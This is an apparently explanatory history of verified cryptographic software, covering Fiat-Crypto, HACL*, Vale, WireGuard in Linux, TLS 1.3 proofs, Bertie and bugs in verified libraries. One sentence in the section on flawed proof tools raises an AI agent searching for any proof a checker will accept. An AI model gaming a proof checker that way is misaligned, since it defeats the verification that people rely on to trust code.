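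In the paper, Erbsen and colleagues surveyed 26 bugs in handwritten code of this kind. About two thirds involved carries, limb sizes or other details of how programs represent large numbers. Fiat-Crypto rules out such bugs in the code it generates. Verified field arithmetic would not have prevented most of the others, which were in curve formulas or complete primitives, such as a missing special case or a failure to check that a point was on the curve.

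### Verified code after 2020

Inversion was an obvious next target. Programs usually store points as fractions to avoid dividing at every step, so they must invert a number at the end. In the toy field, the inverse of 3 is 681, because 3·681 = 2·1021 + 1. The traditional method raises the number to the power of the prime minus 2, which takes a long series of multiplications. This series was written by hand in BoringSSL's P-256 file.

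Hvass, Aranha and Spitters (2021), in *High-assurance field inversion for curve-based cryptography*, extended Fiat-Crypto to generate a newer constant-time field inversion method for any prime. It was faster than the traditional method in most of their tests, by a factor of up to two. They named three projects that already used it, including the programming language Zig but not BoringSSL.

By September 2025, BoringSSL had replaced its handwritten C for adding and doubling P-256 points with code from Bedrock2, a small C-like language whose programs can be proved correct in Coq. This extended verification to whole point operations, including the kind of special case that the 2017 version mishandled. In the small build, which BoringSSL's *Import Bedrock code for P-256 point double, add* associates with client use, key exchange became 10% faster and checking signatures 8% faster, while signing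 became 3.5% slower. The nistz256 code for servers did not change.

BoringSSL reduced its dependence on C compilers by adding assembly versions of the most heavily used operations, multiplication and squaring, for both curves. These versions run on processors that support the ADX instructions. A tool called CryptOpt generates them from Fiat-Crypto's templates, and a checker included with Fiat-Crypto confirms that each one computes the right function. BoringSSL's *Add saturated X25519 for x86_64+ADX running Linux* reports that multiplying an arbitrary point became 31% faster.

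As of mid-2026, developers still edited some of the generated files by hand. According to the README in BoringSSL's Fiat-Crypto directory, they change some 64-bit C files to suit each platform's way of adding with a carry, and mark the changes. They also edit the assembly so that debugging tools can trace function calls. They rerun the checker on the edited assembly, but rely on unit tests for the tracing itself. Mozilla's automatic comparison for NSS would reject a hand-edited C file.

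The translated Bedrock2 code also relies on a file whose name includes "unverified platform". The Curve25519 code that calls the generated arithmetic still came partly from an older handwritten program, according to comments in BoringSSL's source in August 2026.

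## 2017–2020: Verified assembly code and the Linux kernel

HACL* and Fiat-Crypto both produced C code, but the fastest cryptographic programs were in assembly language. Many processors have special instructions for cryptography that ordinary C can't express. Intel, for example, added seven for the cipher AES. Ahman and colleagues write that a program using such instructions can be 8 to 10 times as fast as plain C, and 3 to 4 times as fast as handwritten assembly without them. C compilers let programmers request particular instructions, but programmers then have to trust the compiler, usually with its most aggressive optimisations switched on.

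### How Vale models a processor

Project Everest therefore developed Vale, a language for writing assembly programs together with their proofs. Vale code looks like ordinary assembly with contracts similar to those in HACL*. The first version used Dafny, another Microsoft proof language. The team later moved Vale to F*, partly so that one theorem could cover both C and assembly.

The proofs depend on a model of the processor that the team wrote in the proof language. The model describes the registers, flags and memory, and defines how each instruction changes them. Ahman and colleagues give a small example that copies register rax into register rbx, then adds rax to rbx twice. If rax holds 5, rbx becomes 5, then 10, then 15. A contract for this procedure could require that three times rax fits in 64 bits, and guarantee that rbx ends up holding three times rax.

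Vale translates the procedure into a list of instructions in F*, along with lemmas that help F* verify their effects one at a time. Once the proof succeeds, a small program prints the list as text for an ordinary assembler, so the code never passes through a C compiler. The processor model and the printer belong to the trusted base, but Vale's translator doesn't, because a mistake there makes the proof fail instead of producing a false theorem.

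Even the tiny example requires a surprising amount of work from the solver Z3. The model stores registers as entries in a table, so Z3 has to prove that rax and rbx are different entries and look up their current values after every step. This bookkeeping made long procedures very slow to verify. In the F* version, a verified function does the bookkeeping first, so Z3 only has to prove the arithmetic, here that r + r + r = 3r.

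The model also records which branches a program takes and which memory addresses it uses. The team wrote a checker that follows secrets through the instructions, and proved once that secrets cannot affect the branches or addresses of any program it accepts. This guarantee covers the final instructions, whereas HACL*'s ends at the C code. All the Vale code passed. The checker also revealed that an OpenSSL routine, which the team had ported to Vale, left data derived from secrets in memory when it finished.

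### Joining assembly to C

Most of a cryptographic library doesn't need assembly, so the team wanted C programs that could call Vale routines without leaving a gap between the proofs of the C and the assembly, where an error could easily hide. Windows and Linux, for instance, pass a function's inputs in different registers, and an otherwise correct routine will return the wrong result if it reads the wrong register.

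The models of C and assembly were both written in F*, so a proof about a C program could treat a call to an assembly routine as running the processor model on that routine. F* checked that the inputs arrived in the right registers and that the routine met the contract the C program relied on. The team first generated a separate connecting layer for each routine, and later proved a single general layer correct for all of them. The problem stayed manageable because assembly never called back into C.

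*EverCrypt* (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2019) used this method to combine code from HACL* and Vale in one library. Programmers can switch hash functions by changing a single line of code. When the library starts, it checks which features the processor supports and selects the fastest suitable implementation. This selection is safe because every implementation of an algorithm has been proved to meet the same specification.

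Microsoft's *EverCrypt cryptographic provider offers developers greater security assurances* introduced EverCrypt as the first fully verified library of its kind. According to a Microsoft Research post on Project Everest, the initial release had 23,000 lines of C and 18,000 lines of assembly, generated from 107,000 lines of F*, and took about three person-years.

Ahman and colleagues admit that no outside user has yet asked for the automatic selection. Most users already had their own code for detecting processor features, and it was often more precise. They took individual algorithms instead, as Mozilla had done with HACL*.

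### Catching up with OpenSSL on AES-GCM

AES-GCM encrypts data with AES and adds a tag that reveals tampering. It protects over 91% of secure web traffic, so a verified library that was slow at AES-GCM had little chance of replacing OpenSSL. The table converts the ratios that Ahman and colleagues report into running times relative to OpenSSL's assembly, which is set to 1.

| Implementation of AES-GCM | Running time |
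|---|---|
| OpenSSL, assembly | 1 |
| First verified version, all assembly | 6.5 |
| First verified version, assembly and C | about 10 |
| HACL*, all C | about 24,000 |
| Later verified port of OpenSSL's assembly | 1 or less |

The first verified version already used Intel's AES instructions, so OpenSSL's remaining advantage came from how its developers had arranged the instructions. A processor can begin an instruction before finishing the previous one if it doesn't need the previous one's result. OpenSSL therefore encrypts six blocks of data at a time. It also runs the encryption 12 blocks ahead of the tag calculation, so that it can alternate between instructions for both tasks and instructions that fetch data from memory.

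This arrangement is hard to verify because the program is always partway through several tasks. The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds on every pass, and here it has to describe all the unfinished work. One member of the team was convinced for two days that OpenSSL's code was wrong in a rare case, before finding an invariant that proved it right. Everest usually wrote new code, but for AES-GCM it matched OpenSSL's speed only by verifying OpenSSL's design unchanged.

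The team later found a method that takes less work. A programmer writes and verifies a tidy version, with encryption first and the tag afterwards, and a program then rearranges the instructions in steps that provably preserve the result. The tidy version needed only a third as many lines of proof. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm to search for the best arrangement on each type of processor. Some of the resulting versions were up to 27% faster than OpenSSL, but nobody has deployed any of them.

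### Two chains of carries for Curve25519

Curve25519 has a different bottleneck. On a 64-bit processor, each field element takes up four or five machine words, and the carries between them slow the calculation.

Intel's ADX instructions keep two carries in separate flags, so two additions can proceed side by side. As a decimal example, suppose a program has to add 68·7 to a running total of 48. The single-digit products are 56 and 42. Their last digits contribute 6 + 20 = 26, and their first digits contribute 50 + 400 = 450. Adding 26 to 48 gives 74, with a carry from the ones to the tens. Adding 450 gives 524, with a carry from the tens to the hundreds. A processor that can keep only one carry has to finish the first addition before it starts the second, or use extra instructions to save the carry.

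In 2017 Thomaz Oliveira and colleagues published a version of Curve25519 that used ADX and was much faster than its predecessors. Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for encrypting network traffic, were interested. They lost their enthusiasm when differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results, exposed several bugs.

The Everest team redesigned Oliveira's program. They wrote the field arithmetic in Vale and the rest of the calculation in HACL*, and proved the HACL* part correct for any correct field arithmetic. The same proof therefore covered a pure C version for processors without ADX. According to Ahman and colleagues, both versions set speed records when they appeared in 2019. The C version was faster than Fiat-Crypto's and even a popular assembly program, while the ADX version was faster than every known implementation, including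 Oliveira's. NSS later adopted the ADX version for Firefox, and WireGuard's developers used it in Linux.

### WireGuard and the dispute over Zinc

WireGuard creates virtual private networks, which carry encrypted traffic between computers over the public internet. On Linux it runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but in early 2018 users still had to install it separately. On 18 January its creator, Jason Donenfeld, announced in *Formally Verified Cryptographic Primitive Implementations* (2018) that WireGuard now used HACL* for Curve25519 on 64-bit machines and Fiat-Crypto on 32-bit ones. Both were faster than the versions of donna they replaced. On one laptop, HACL* took 109,783 processor cycles compared with donna's 121,794, and Fiat-Crypto took 232,710 compared with 411,588. Donenfeld stressed that WireGuard's other primitives remained unverified for now.

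On 31 July Donenfeld proposed adding WireGuard to Linux, together with a new cryptographic library for the kernel. The library's name, Zinc, stood for "Zinc Is Not crypto/", a reference to the directory that held the kernel's existing cryptographic system. In that system, a program requests an algorithm by name and the kernel chooses an implementation, which may run on a separate accelerator chip that returns its result later. Donenfeld argued that this flexibility led to misuse and wasted time, and that most kernel code needed only plain functions it could call directly. Cryptographers also preferred simple code because they could verify it.

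Eric Biggers, another kernel developer, replied the next day. Biggers (2018) called the work great in general but had many objections to Zinc:

- The proposal added more than 24,000 lines in one piece, so nobody could comment properly on each implementation.
- It duplicated ChaCha20 and Poly1305 code already in the kernel, without moving existing users to the new versions.
- It couldn't use accelerator chips, and Donenfeld hadn't discussed that drawback.
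- Some of the assembly came from OpenSSL, whose licence might not be compatible with the kernel's.
- It oversold the verification.

The last objection was fair. Donenfeld had written that Zinc used verified code "wherever possible and performant", but the claim applied only to the two C versions of Curve25519. They made up 1,589 of the proposal's 24,452 lines, or about 6.5%, and Donenfeld had edited both after they were generated. The rest included thousands of lines of unverified assembly. Biggers warned that Poly1305 code was especially prone to overflow bugs that tests rarely trigger, and asked Donenfeld not to imply that most of Zinc was verified.

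The argument also became personal. In October Ard Biesheuvel, who had written some of the kernel's existing cryptographic code, told Donenfeld that the name Zinc was "needlessly divisive and condescending". Others asked whether Donenfeld, as Zinc's maintainer, would refuse algorithms he disliked, even if users needed them to meet national standards.

The verified Curve25519 code had to wait because it was part of the same proposal, although none of these objections was to that code. In March 2019 Herbert Xu, who maintained the kernel's cryptographic system, suggested separating Zinc's interface from its new implementations. Miller (2019), the maintainer of the networking code, completely agreed.

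The deadlock ended that autumn. On 25 September, Donenfeld reported in *WireGuard to port to existing Crypto API* (2019) that Miller would accept WireGuard only if it used the existing system. Donenfeld still thought that system had serious problems, but he agreed to convert WireGuard, partly because someone else would do it otherwise. The same day, Biesheuvel's *crypto: wireguard using the existing crypto API* (2019) offered changes to make the existing system more suitable, for example by removing the need to allocate memory for every request.

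In the end WireGuard didn't have to convert. By 19 November, according to Donenfeld, other developers had decided to accept parts of Zinc, and the first part was already in. The Zinc name and some of the design were gone, but the code kept the plain functions that programs could call directly. Biesheuvel had moved it into the lib/crypto directory and made each algorithm a separate option. Biggers had suggested almost the same arrangement in the first reply, 15 months earlier.

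### Verified code in the kernel

The two verified C versions of Curve25519 first appeared in Linux 5.5, in January 2020. WireGuard followed in Linux 5.6, in March. On recent Intel-compatible processors, however, both releases used a faster, unverified ADX program by Armando Faz-Hernández, one of Oliveira's co-authors.

On 13 February 2020 Xu accepted a change from Donenfeld that replaced this program with the verified code from HACL* and Vale, and it reached users in Linux 5.7. Donenfeld (2020) tested ten processors and described the new code as about 1% slower on older designs and slightly faster on newer ones. The verified code was faster on four of the ten and slower on six, ranging from 1.6% faster to 1.3% slower. The speed record therefore didn't carry over to the kernel, but switching to verified code made little difference to performance.

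The change left one function unverified, although that function called verified field arithmetic. It multiplies the curve's standard starting point, a step required to create a new key. WireGuard uses it in every handshake, because each handshake needs a new key.

Linux still had this mixture of code in 2026:

| Processor | Curve25519 code in Linux | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit Intel-compatible, with ADX | HACL* and Vale | Everything except multiplying the starting point |
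| Most other 64-bit | HACL* in C | The whole calculation, before manual edits |
| Most 32-bit | Fiat-Crypto in C | Field arithmetic, before manual edits |
| 32-bit ARM with vector instructions | Handwritten assembly | Nothing |

The edits made the C code suitable for the kernel and, in Donenfeld's words, "generally less horrendous looking". Donenfeld tried to preserve what the proofs had established, but the proofs apply to the generated files, not the edited ones. The kernel's copy of the HACL* file includes a comment that it "has been tweaked".

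The kernel's developers have since come to share Donenfeld's view of the interface. In September 2025 Biggers, who by then maintained lib/crypto, gathered all the Curve25519 code there and removed access through the old system, which nothing used any more. The *History log of /linux/lib/crypto/x86/curve25519.h* also records his plan to move most users of another algorithm, MD5, to functions they call directly.

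Verification has spread much less. ChaCha20 and Poly1305, which protect all the data WireGuard sends, still run mainly as unverified assembly. In October 2026 developers corrected how C code passed message lengths to these routines. According to the WireGuard repository's log, the C declarations gave the length as a 32-bit number on several processors, while the assembly read 64 bits. No existing caller triggered an error, but EverCrypt's proofs about calls between C and assembly are meant to rule out this kind of mismatch.

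Biggers's warning about Poly1305 also proved right. The same month, developers fixed a lost carry in the kernel's version for 64-bit ARM processors. When the routine converted its running total from 26-bit limbs to 64-bit words, it put the last carry in one register, but the next step read a different one. The error occurs only when 76 particular bits of the total are all ones, so random tests would almost never find it. HACL* had included verified C code for Poly1305 since 2017.

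## 2013–2026: Proofs about the TLS protocol and the handshake code left unverified

The verified code in Firefox, Chrome and Linux computes primitives. Other code decides which messages to send, checks that replies arrive in the right order, and passes the right values to the primitives. Mistakes in that code can undo all the protection the primitives provide. Beurdouche's doctoral thesis describes flaws of this kind that went unnoticed for years and led to updates of all major browsers. Java's TLS client, for example, let a server present a certificate and then skip the rest of the handshake. An attacker could copy any website's certificate, which is public, skip the step that proves ownership of it, and receive the user's data unencrypted.

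TLS 1.3 has many proofs of its design, but few programs that run it have a proof of their handshake code.

### What the analysis of TLS 1.3 found

miTLS, a joint project of Microsoft and Inria, produced a verified program for TLS 1.2 in 2013. Its authors wrote it in F#, a high-level language, as a reference for other developers and did not intend anyone to deploy it. It was most useful for exposing flaws in TLS itself. Barbosa and colleagues credit the work with discovering two new attacks and leading to a third, Triple Handshake, in which a malicious server impersonates its own client to another server. Correct code would not have prevented that attack, because the fault was in the standard.

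Before TLS 1.3, the protocol's designers had mostly waited for attacks and then patched the protocol. When work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014, they invited researchers to analyse the drafts before the standard was published. There were 28 drafts by 2018, and an analysis could be out of date within months. Machine-checked proofs were easier to update, because researchers could change the model and run the tool again.

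Much of this work used ProVerif and Tamarin, which search for attacks in the Dolev–Yao model, where encryption is a perfect black box. Barbosa and colleagues list three main findings:

- In draft 10, Tamarin revealed that an attacker might impersonate a client that was resuming an earlier connection. Draft 11 fixed this.
- ProVerif revealed an attack on client authentication when the client sends data before the server has replied. Draft 13 fixed this.
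- In draft 21, Tamarin revealed unexpected behaviour that ruled out some strong forms of authentication.

*TLS 1.3 Verification* (Blanchet, 2017) describes a plan to combine ProVerif with CryptoVerif, which uses the more realistic computational model. The team also wanted to extract the ProVerif model from a working program, RefTLS, so that the model and the code would stay consistent. RefTLS was written in JavaScript and, like miTLS, was not meant for everyday use.

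Draft 11 also closed a weakness that let attackers force a connection back to an older version of TLS. It worked as follows:

1. The client's first message offers TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2. Nothing protects this message yet.
2. An attacker on the network changes it so that the client appears to support only TLS 1.2.
3. The server correctly chooses TLS 1.2.
4. The attacker exploits a known weakness of TLS 1.2. In the Logjam attack, it tricks both sides into a key exchange with 512-bit numbers, which are small enough for it to work out the shared secret.
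5. Each side ends the handshake with a code computed from the secret and all the messages, which should expose any tampering. The attacker now knows the secret, so it can forge these codes.

The fix uses the 32-byte random number in the server's reply. If a server supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to TLS 1.2, the last eight bytes of that number must be the letters DOWNGRD followed by the byte 01. If a client that offered TLS 1.3 finds this marker, someone has changed its offer, and the client ends the connection. The attacker can't remove the marker, because in TLS 1.2 the server signs the random number together with its part of the key exchange. A server too old for TLS 1.3 would produce the marker by accident only once in 2^64 connections. The fix doesn't work with an older form of key exchange in which the client encrypts the secret with the server's RSA key, because the server then signs nothing.

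According to Ahman and colleagues, this change came from a pen-and-paper analysis by members of Project Everest, so the improvements in TLS 1.3 did not all come from computer-aided analysis. The proofs also hold only under certain conditions. Ahman and colleagues mention a remaining attack that reflects a party's messages back to it, which is possible when more than one client and one server share a key arranged in advance, because TLS does not record who holds that key.

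### Project Everest's plan and its result

Four Microsoft researchers wrote the proposal for Project Everest, which was meant to replace the software behind https within five years. Twenty-five people initially expressed interest in taking part, 21 of them at Microsoft.

| Goal in 2016 | Result |
|---|---|
| Primitives in C and assembly | Verified and widely used |
| Code that reads and validates certificates | A proof that the certificate encoding is unambiguous, with code only in OCaml |
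| TLS record layer, which encrypts data after the handshake | Verified C code |
| TLS handshake | A complete program for TLS 1.3, but no full proof |
| HTTPS itself, including rules for cookies | Not attempted |

The record layer proof connected the security of the encrypted stream to the code that produced it, including the message formats and the HACL* primitives it used. The team later did the same for QUIC, a newer protocol that uses the TLS handshake.

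The handshake was much harder, largely because of its key schedule. TLS 1.3 derives a chain of keys from the shared secret for the rest of the handshake, the user's data and resuming the connection later. Some of the information that distinguishes one connection from another enters this chain only at the end, so several connections may share the same intermediate keys, and a proof can't treat each connection separately.

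The team developed a method called state-separating proofs, which divides each game into modules with their own memory. A proof can replace one module with an idealised version and leave the others unchanged. They used this method to prove that the final keys are secure if at least one of the secrets used to derive them is secure. But the proof was on paper and had been checked only by people. Some members built SSProve, a tool for checking such proofs in Rocq, but the project ended before anyone connected the tool to the TLS code.

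Ahman and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the handshake unfinished. They had tried to prove the low-level code secure in essentially one step, which required knowledge of the TLS standard, systems programming, F* and cryptographic proofs. "No one person in the team was expert in all of this," they write. In hindsight, they think it might have helped to prove that the code matched a simpler model and then prove the model secure. They had used this kind of layering successfully in HACL*.

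An attempt in 2019 to check the new kind of proof in F* worked only for fairly simple constructions. The pandemic then made collaboration harder, and in 2020 the F* developers turned to EverParse, a tool they had originally written for TLS that generates verified code for reading messages. Microsoft wanted it for Windows, which was a more immediate opportunity. Since 2021, code generated by EverParse has checked the headers of every network message in part of the company's cloud service.

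Microsoft also used Everest's handshake code by default in msquic, its implementation of QUIC, from about 2018 until the standard Windows library supported TLS 1.3. The code relied on an unverified memory allocator, and its security proof was unfinished.

### Bert13 combines three tools

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who had worked on miTLS and Everest, returned to the problem at Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software. NLnet's *Bertie* lists a grant from February 2022 to April 2024 for a verified TLS 1.3 program. *Formal Security and Functional Verification of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations in Rust* (Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as Bert13.

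Choosing Rust saved a lot of work. Bhargavan estimated in a 2025 talk, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, that 90% of the time spent verifying C and assembly goes into proving memory safety. The Rust compiler guarantees memory safety for programs written in the language's safe subset. The compiler also helps keep messages in order. Each step of Bert13's handshake uses up the previous state and returns a new one, and the compiler rejects code that tries to reuse an old state.

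A translator called hax converts the Rust code into the languages of three proof tools. Hansen (2025), in *High Assurance Cryptographic Software using Rust and Rocq*, a thesis that includes the Bert13 paper, gives these figures:

| Tool | Lines of Rust analysed | What it proves | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSProve | 425 | The key schedule produces secure keys | 11 min 17 s |
| ProVerif | 1,723 | The server is genuine and the session keys stay secret | 20 s |
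| F* | 3,264 | The code never crashes, and messages have only one meaning | 1 min 21 s |

ProVerif proves that whenever a client completes a handshake with a server, that server has completed it with the same keys, unless the attacker has stolen the server's private key. If the researchers remove the exception for stolen keys, ProVerif finds the obvious attack within three seconds, a useful check that the theorem isn't vacuous.

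This proof treats messages and keys as symbols. It assumes that the key schedule is secure, which the SSProve proof is meant to establish, and that each message can be read in only one way. A proof in F* supports the second assumption by showing that, for the client's first message, encoding the client's random number, public key, server name and session ticket and then decoding the result gives back the same four values. A client and server that have seen the same bytes therefore agree on what those bytes mean.

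F* also found bugs. An early version of the server read a 2-byte version number and a 32-byte random number without checking that the message was long enough, so any message shorter than 34 bytes could crash it. Adding a length check fixed the problem.

Bert13 is fast enough for small devices, completing a handshake with X25519 in 5.3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3. It also works with Firefox and Chrome, so its interpretation of the standard has been tested against widely used programs.

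Ahman and colleagues call Bert13 a milestone that delivers, "in a sense", what Everest had aimed for, but they add that a single theorem about the security of TLS "remains elusive". The three proofs use different logics, and no tool checks that the conclusions of one match the assumptions of another. Hansen and colleagues accepted this because a single tool would have suited one task and made the rest much harder. Bhargavan co-wrote both papers, so one of the critics also worked on Bert13. Ahman and colleagues also doubt that a single theorem would make much difference to people who use the code.

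The individual proofs also have more practical gaps. The security theorem for the key schedule depends on six lemmas. Cryspen's *Security and Functional Correctness Proofs for Bertie* proves the main one and marks the others "Admitted", which tells Rocq to accept a statement without proof. It argues that the admitted lemmas follow from the correctness of the primitives in libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, but Rocq has not checked that argument. The translated key schedule is also patched by hand before the proof is run, so if the patch contains an error, the proof might not apply to the Rust code.

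### Two bugs outside the proofs

On 7 March 2026 a security consultancy reported two serious bugs in the program, which Cryspen calls Bertie. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), the client confirms that the server holds the private key matching the certificate's public key, but does not check the certificate's name, expiry date or issuer. An attacker can therefore create a certificate for any website and impersonate it.

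The paper had stated that Bertie leaves this check to the application that uses it, so the omission was a documented limit and doesn't contradict the ProVerif theorem. The limit is still dangerous, because an application that relies on Bertie alone gets no protection against impostors, even though "server authentication" is one of the properties the paper proves. Symbolic Software calls this "verification theatre".

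The other bug lets anyone crash a Bertie server with one message containing a malformed public key, because the code that decodes the key stops the whole program instead of returning an error. A malicious server can crash a client in a similar way. This is harder to reconcile with the paper, which reports a proof that all 3,000-odd lines of the protocol code are free of such crashes. The faulty lines are in the file that connects Bertie to libcrux. The paper describes that part as a wrapper around an external library, so it was probably outside the verification boundary. Cryspen's notes on the proofs warn that code beyond this boundary may still crash. When the authors applied F* to the code that reads messages, it caught the same type of mistake.

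The report on Bertie was part of a bitter dispute. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its earlier proposed fixes for other libraries, blocked its account and called its disclosures irresponsible. Cryspen responded publicly on 12 February, before the Bertie report. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, quotes the company as saying that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. A similar defence for the two Bertie bugs would depend on which parts of the code were verified, which users can't learn from the word "verified".

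### The handshake in Firefox and Chrome

Firefox's handshake code is part of NSS, and Chrome's is part of BoringSSL. Developers wrote both by hand, mainly in C for NSS and C++ for BoringSSL, and no published machine-checked proof appears to cover either. Both browsers follow a protocol design that researchers have analysed thoroughly and use some verified primitives, but developers rely on review and testing to check the code that implements the design and calls the primitives.

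In his talk, Bhargavan estimates that verifying the existing code of a library like OpenSSL, from which BoringSSL descends, would take a PhD student many years per component. He concludes that verifying the whole library would be too much work.

Replacing the handshake code is also difficult. Mozilla could swap one version of a primitive for another with few other changes, but a handshake program has to work with the browser's certificate checks, stored sessions, error handling and support for older servers. Ahman and colleagues found that the TLS standard defines the messages between two machines but not the functions that applications call to use the code, and that large replacements may still lack features their users need.

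Bertie supports only TLS 1.3, and its pure Rust version encrypts data only with ChaCha20-Poly1305. Bertie needs additional C code for AES-GCM, which protects most web traffic.

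## 2017–2026: Bugs found in verified libraries and what the proofs had assumed

The bugs in Bertie appear to have been in code its proofs did not cover. Most known bugs in verified cryptographic libraries are of this kind, although a few came from wrong specifications, flawed proof tools or faulty translation into C.

HACL* has the longest record. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that in nine years its developers twice found errors in their specifications, while users more often found bugs in the handwritten C that accompanies the generated code. Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, reuses HACL* code in libcrux, a younger Rust library that also contains newer algorithms. In 2026 there was a public argument over how much of libcrux Cryspen had really verified.

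### Wrong specifications

Bhargavan writes that the developers had to change both the code and the proofs to fix the two errors in HACL*, but does not describe the errors. The code had presumably followed the faulty specifications.

libcrux provides a better documented example in its specification of ML-KEM, a key exchange standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM works with numbers modulo 3329 and shortens many of them to d bits before sending them. To restore a shortened number y, a program computes 3329·y/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor and then dropping the remainder after division, so here they should add 2^(d−1). According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the specification always added 1664. That is the right constant for shortening a number, where the divisor is 3329,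 and its author had apparently copied it into the wrong function.

| d | y | Result in the specification | Result in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The specification disagreed with the standard on every input when d was 1, 4, 5 or 10. When d was 11, the two agreed on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, so Symbolic Software's claim that they disagreed on every input is wrong for that value.

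The Rust program used the right constant, so its users got correct results. F* would have reported the mismatch if it had checked the proof connecting the program to the specification, but the build settings made F* accept that proof unchecked. The error therefore survived from August 2024 until February 2026. Running the specification on published test cases, as the HACL* team did with its own specifications, would have exposed the error, because the specification gets even a single message bit wrong.

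### Flawed proof tools

A soundness bug is a mistake in a proof tool that lets it accept a false statement. Ahman and colleagues count 26 such bugs in F*, three of them still open in 2026. Most came from missing or incorrect checks in the program, but three were flaws in the underlying logic.

One of those three, fixed in 2018, involved the rule that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every permitted input. F* also lets a function that accepts all integers stand in for one that accepts only non-negative integers. Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = |x|. The two agree on every non-negative integer, so careless use of both rules implies that f and g are the same function. Applying f and g to −1 then gives −1 = 1. Any statement can be proved from this contradiction, including that a faulty program is correct.

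Ahman and colleagues argue that most soundness bugs require programs that ordinary users rarely write. They mention no case in which such a bug hid a mistake in a cryptographic routine, and they have yet to find an F* proof that triggered a soundness bug in Z3. Rocq and Lean, which have small proof checkers at their core, have also had soundness bugs.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) makes a similar argument about CompCert, the C compiler verified in Coq. None of CompCert's known bugs were in the verified parts, and it seems unlikely that someone would hit a bug in the proof checker by accident without noticing. This reasoning is less reassuring when an AI agent searches for any proof the checker will accept.

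### Faulty translation into C

KaRaMeL, which translates Low* into C, had six bugs that its developers' paper proof, its internal checks and the C compiler all missed. The developers found them by investigating wrong results in tests of the finished code. Two were in handwritten helper functions. Another made a newly allocated array refer to itself, and a fourth let some arrays expire too early. The developers also learned that adding zero to a null pointer had no defined meaning in C, but the C standards committee changed that rule just before their article went to press.

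The remaining bug concerned arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. In Low*, these numbers wrap around to 0 after 255, so (255 + 1)/2 is 0. C first converts small numbers to a wider type, usually 32 bits, so the sum is 256 and half of it is 128, which fits in 8 bits. A proof would correctly show that the Low* program returns 0, while the C program returned 128.

The two languages agree if the program stores the sum in an 8-bit variable before dividing, because 256 then wraps to 0. A translator can therefore handle most 8-bit code correctly and still get an expression like this one wrong. KaRaMeL now includes an elaborate procedure that makes the C code follow the rules of Low*.

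### Bugs in the code around the proofs

About 1,800 lines of handwritten C accompany the code that HACL* generates. Bhargavan writes that users found bugs in the handwritten code when they ran it on platforms that the project's automatic tests didn't cover.

libcrux had a more serious bug of this type. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, who had earlier written about the lost carry in P-256, reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same random seed on two ARM computers. The library used a special instruction to speed up SHA-3. On processors without it, libcrux ran an unverified substitute, which received the wrong arguments. ML-KEM and the signature algorithm ML-DSA both depend on SHA-3, so the mistake led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures, according to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025). Bhargavan admitted introducing the bug. His test machines had the special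 instruction, so they never ran the substitute.

Proofs can catch bugs like this if they cover the relevant code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes another SHA-3 bug, this time in a Rust port of existing code. SHA-3 produces its output in 8-byte units, and a caller may ask for it in several portions. If a program asks for 3 bytes and then for 13 more, the second call should return the 5 bytes left over from the first unit, followed by the 8 bytes of the next. The faulty routine wrote the 5 bytes but then put the next 8 at the start of the output, which overwrote the 5 and left the last 5 bytes of the output unfilled.

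The bug had no effect when a program requested all its output at once, as many simple tests do, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA request output in several portions. The proof could not be completed for that case, which exposed the mistake.

Some bugs arise when a caller misuses a correct primitive. hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key, is meant to give each message a different number, called a nonce, derived from a counter. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports that the counter had only 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion messages it would return to 0, and the nonces would repeat. The code checked for this, but against a limit too large for a 32-bit number to reach.

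Ciphers such as ChaCha20 turn the key and nonce into a stream of bits and XOR it with the message. If a program encrypts the messages 1100 and 1010 with the same stream, 0111, the ciphertexts are 1011 and 1101. An eavesdropper who XORs the ciphertexts gets 0110, which is also the XOR of the two messages and shows where they differ. The cipher still meets its specification, because the specification takes the nonce as an input. Few users would have run into this bug, since a program sending 1,000 messages a second would need about 50 days to reach the limit.

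hpke-rs also omitted a check that its standard requires after a key exchange. For a few unsuitable points, X25519 correctly returns a shared secret of zero, whatever the secret key. An attacker can send such a point on purpose, so the caller has to reject the result. A proof that X25519 is correct can't show that the caller does so.

### Decryption failures in Signal

A bug in libcrux also affected users of the messaging app Signal. Signal regularly replaces its encryption keys, and its newer system for this uses ML-KEM but divides the exchange into steps. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that a program can compute the first part of its reply before it has the other party's whole public key.

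Libraries don't usually offer ML-KEM in separate steps. Cryspen says in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that it added the necessary functions to libcrux at the request of Signal's developers. The post describes Cryspen's Rust implementation as formally verified for functional correctness.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) attributes decryption failures in Signal to a byte-order bug in libcrux. The library has separate versions of its code for different processors, and they did not handle byte order consistently. A computer can store the number 258 as the bytes 1 and 2, since 258 = 1·256 + 2, or put the 2 first. If one program writes the bytes in one order and another reads them in the other, 258 becomes 513.

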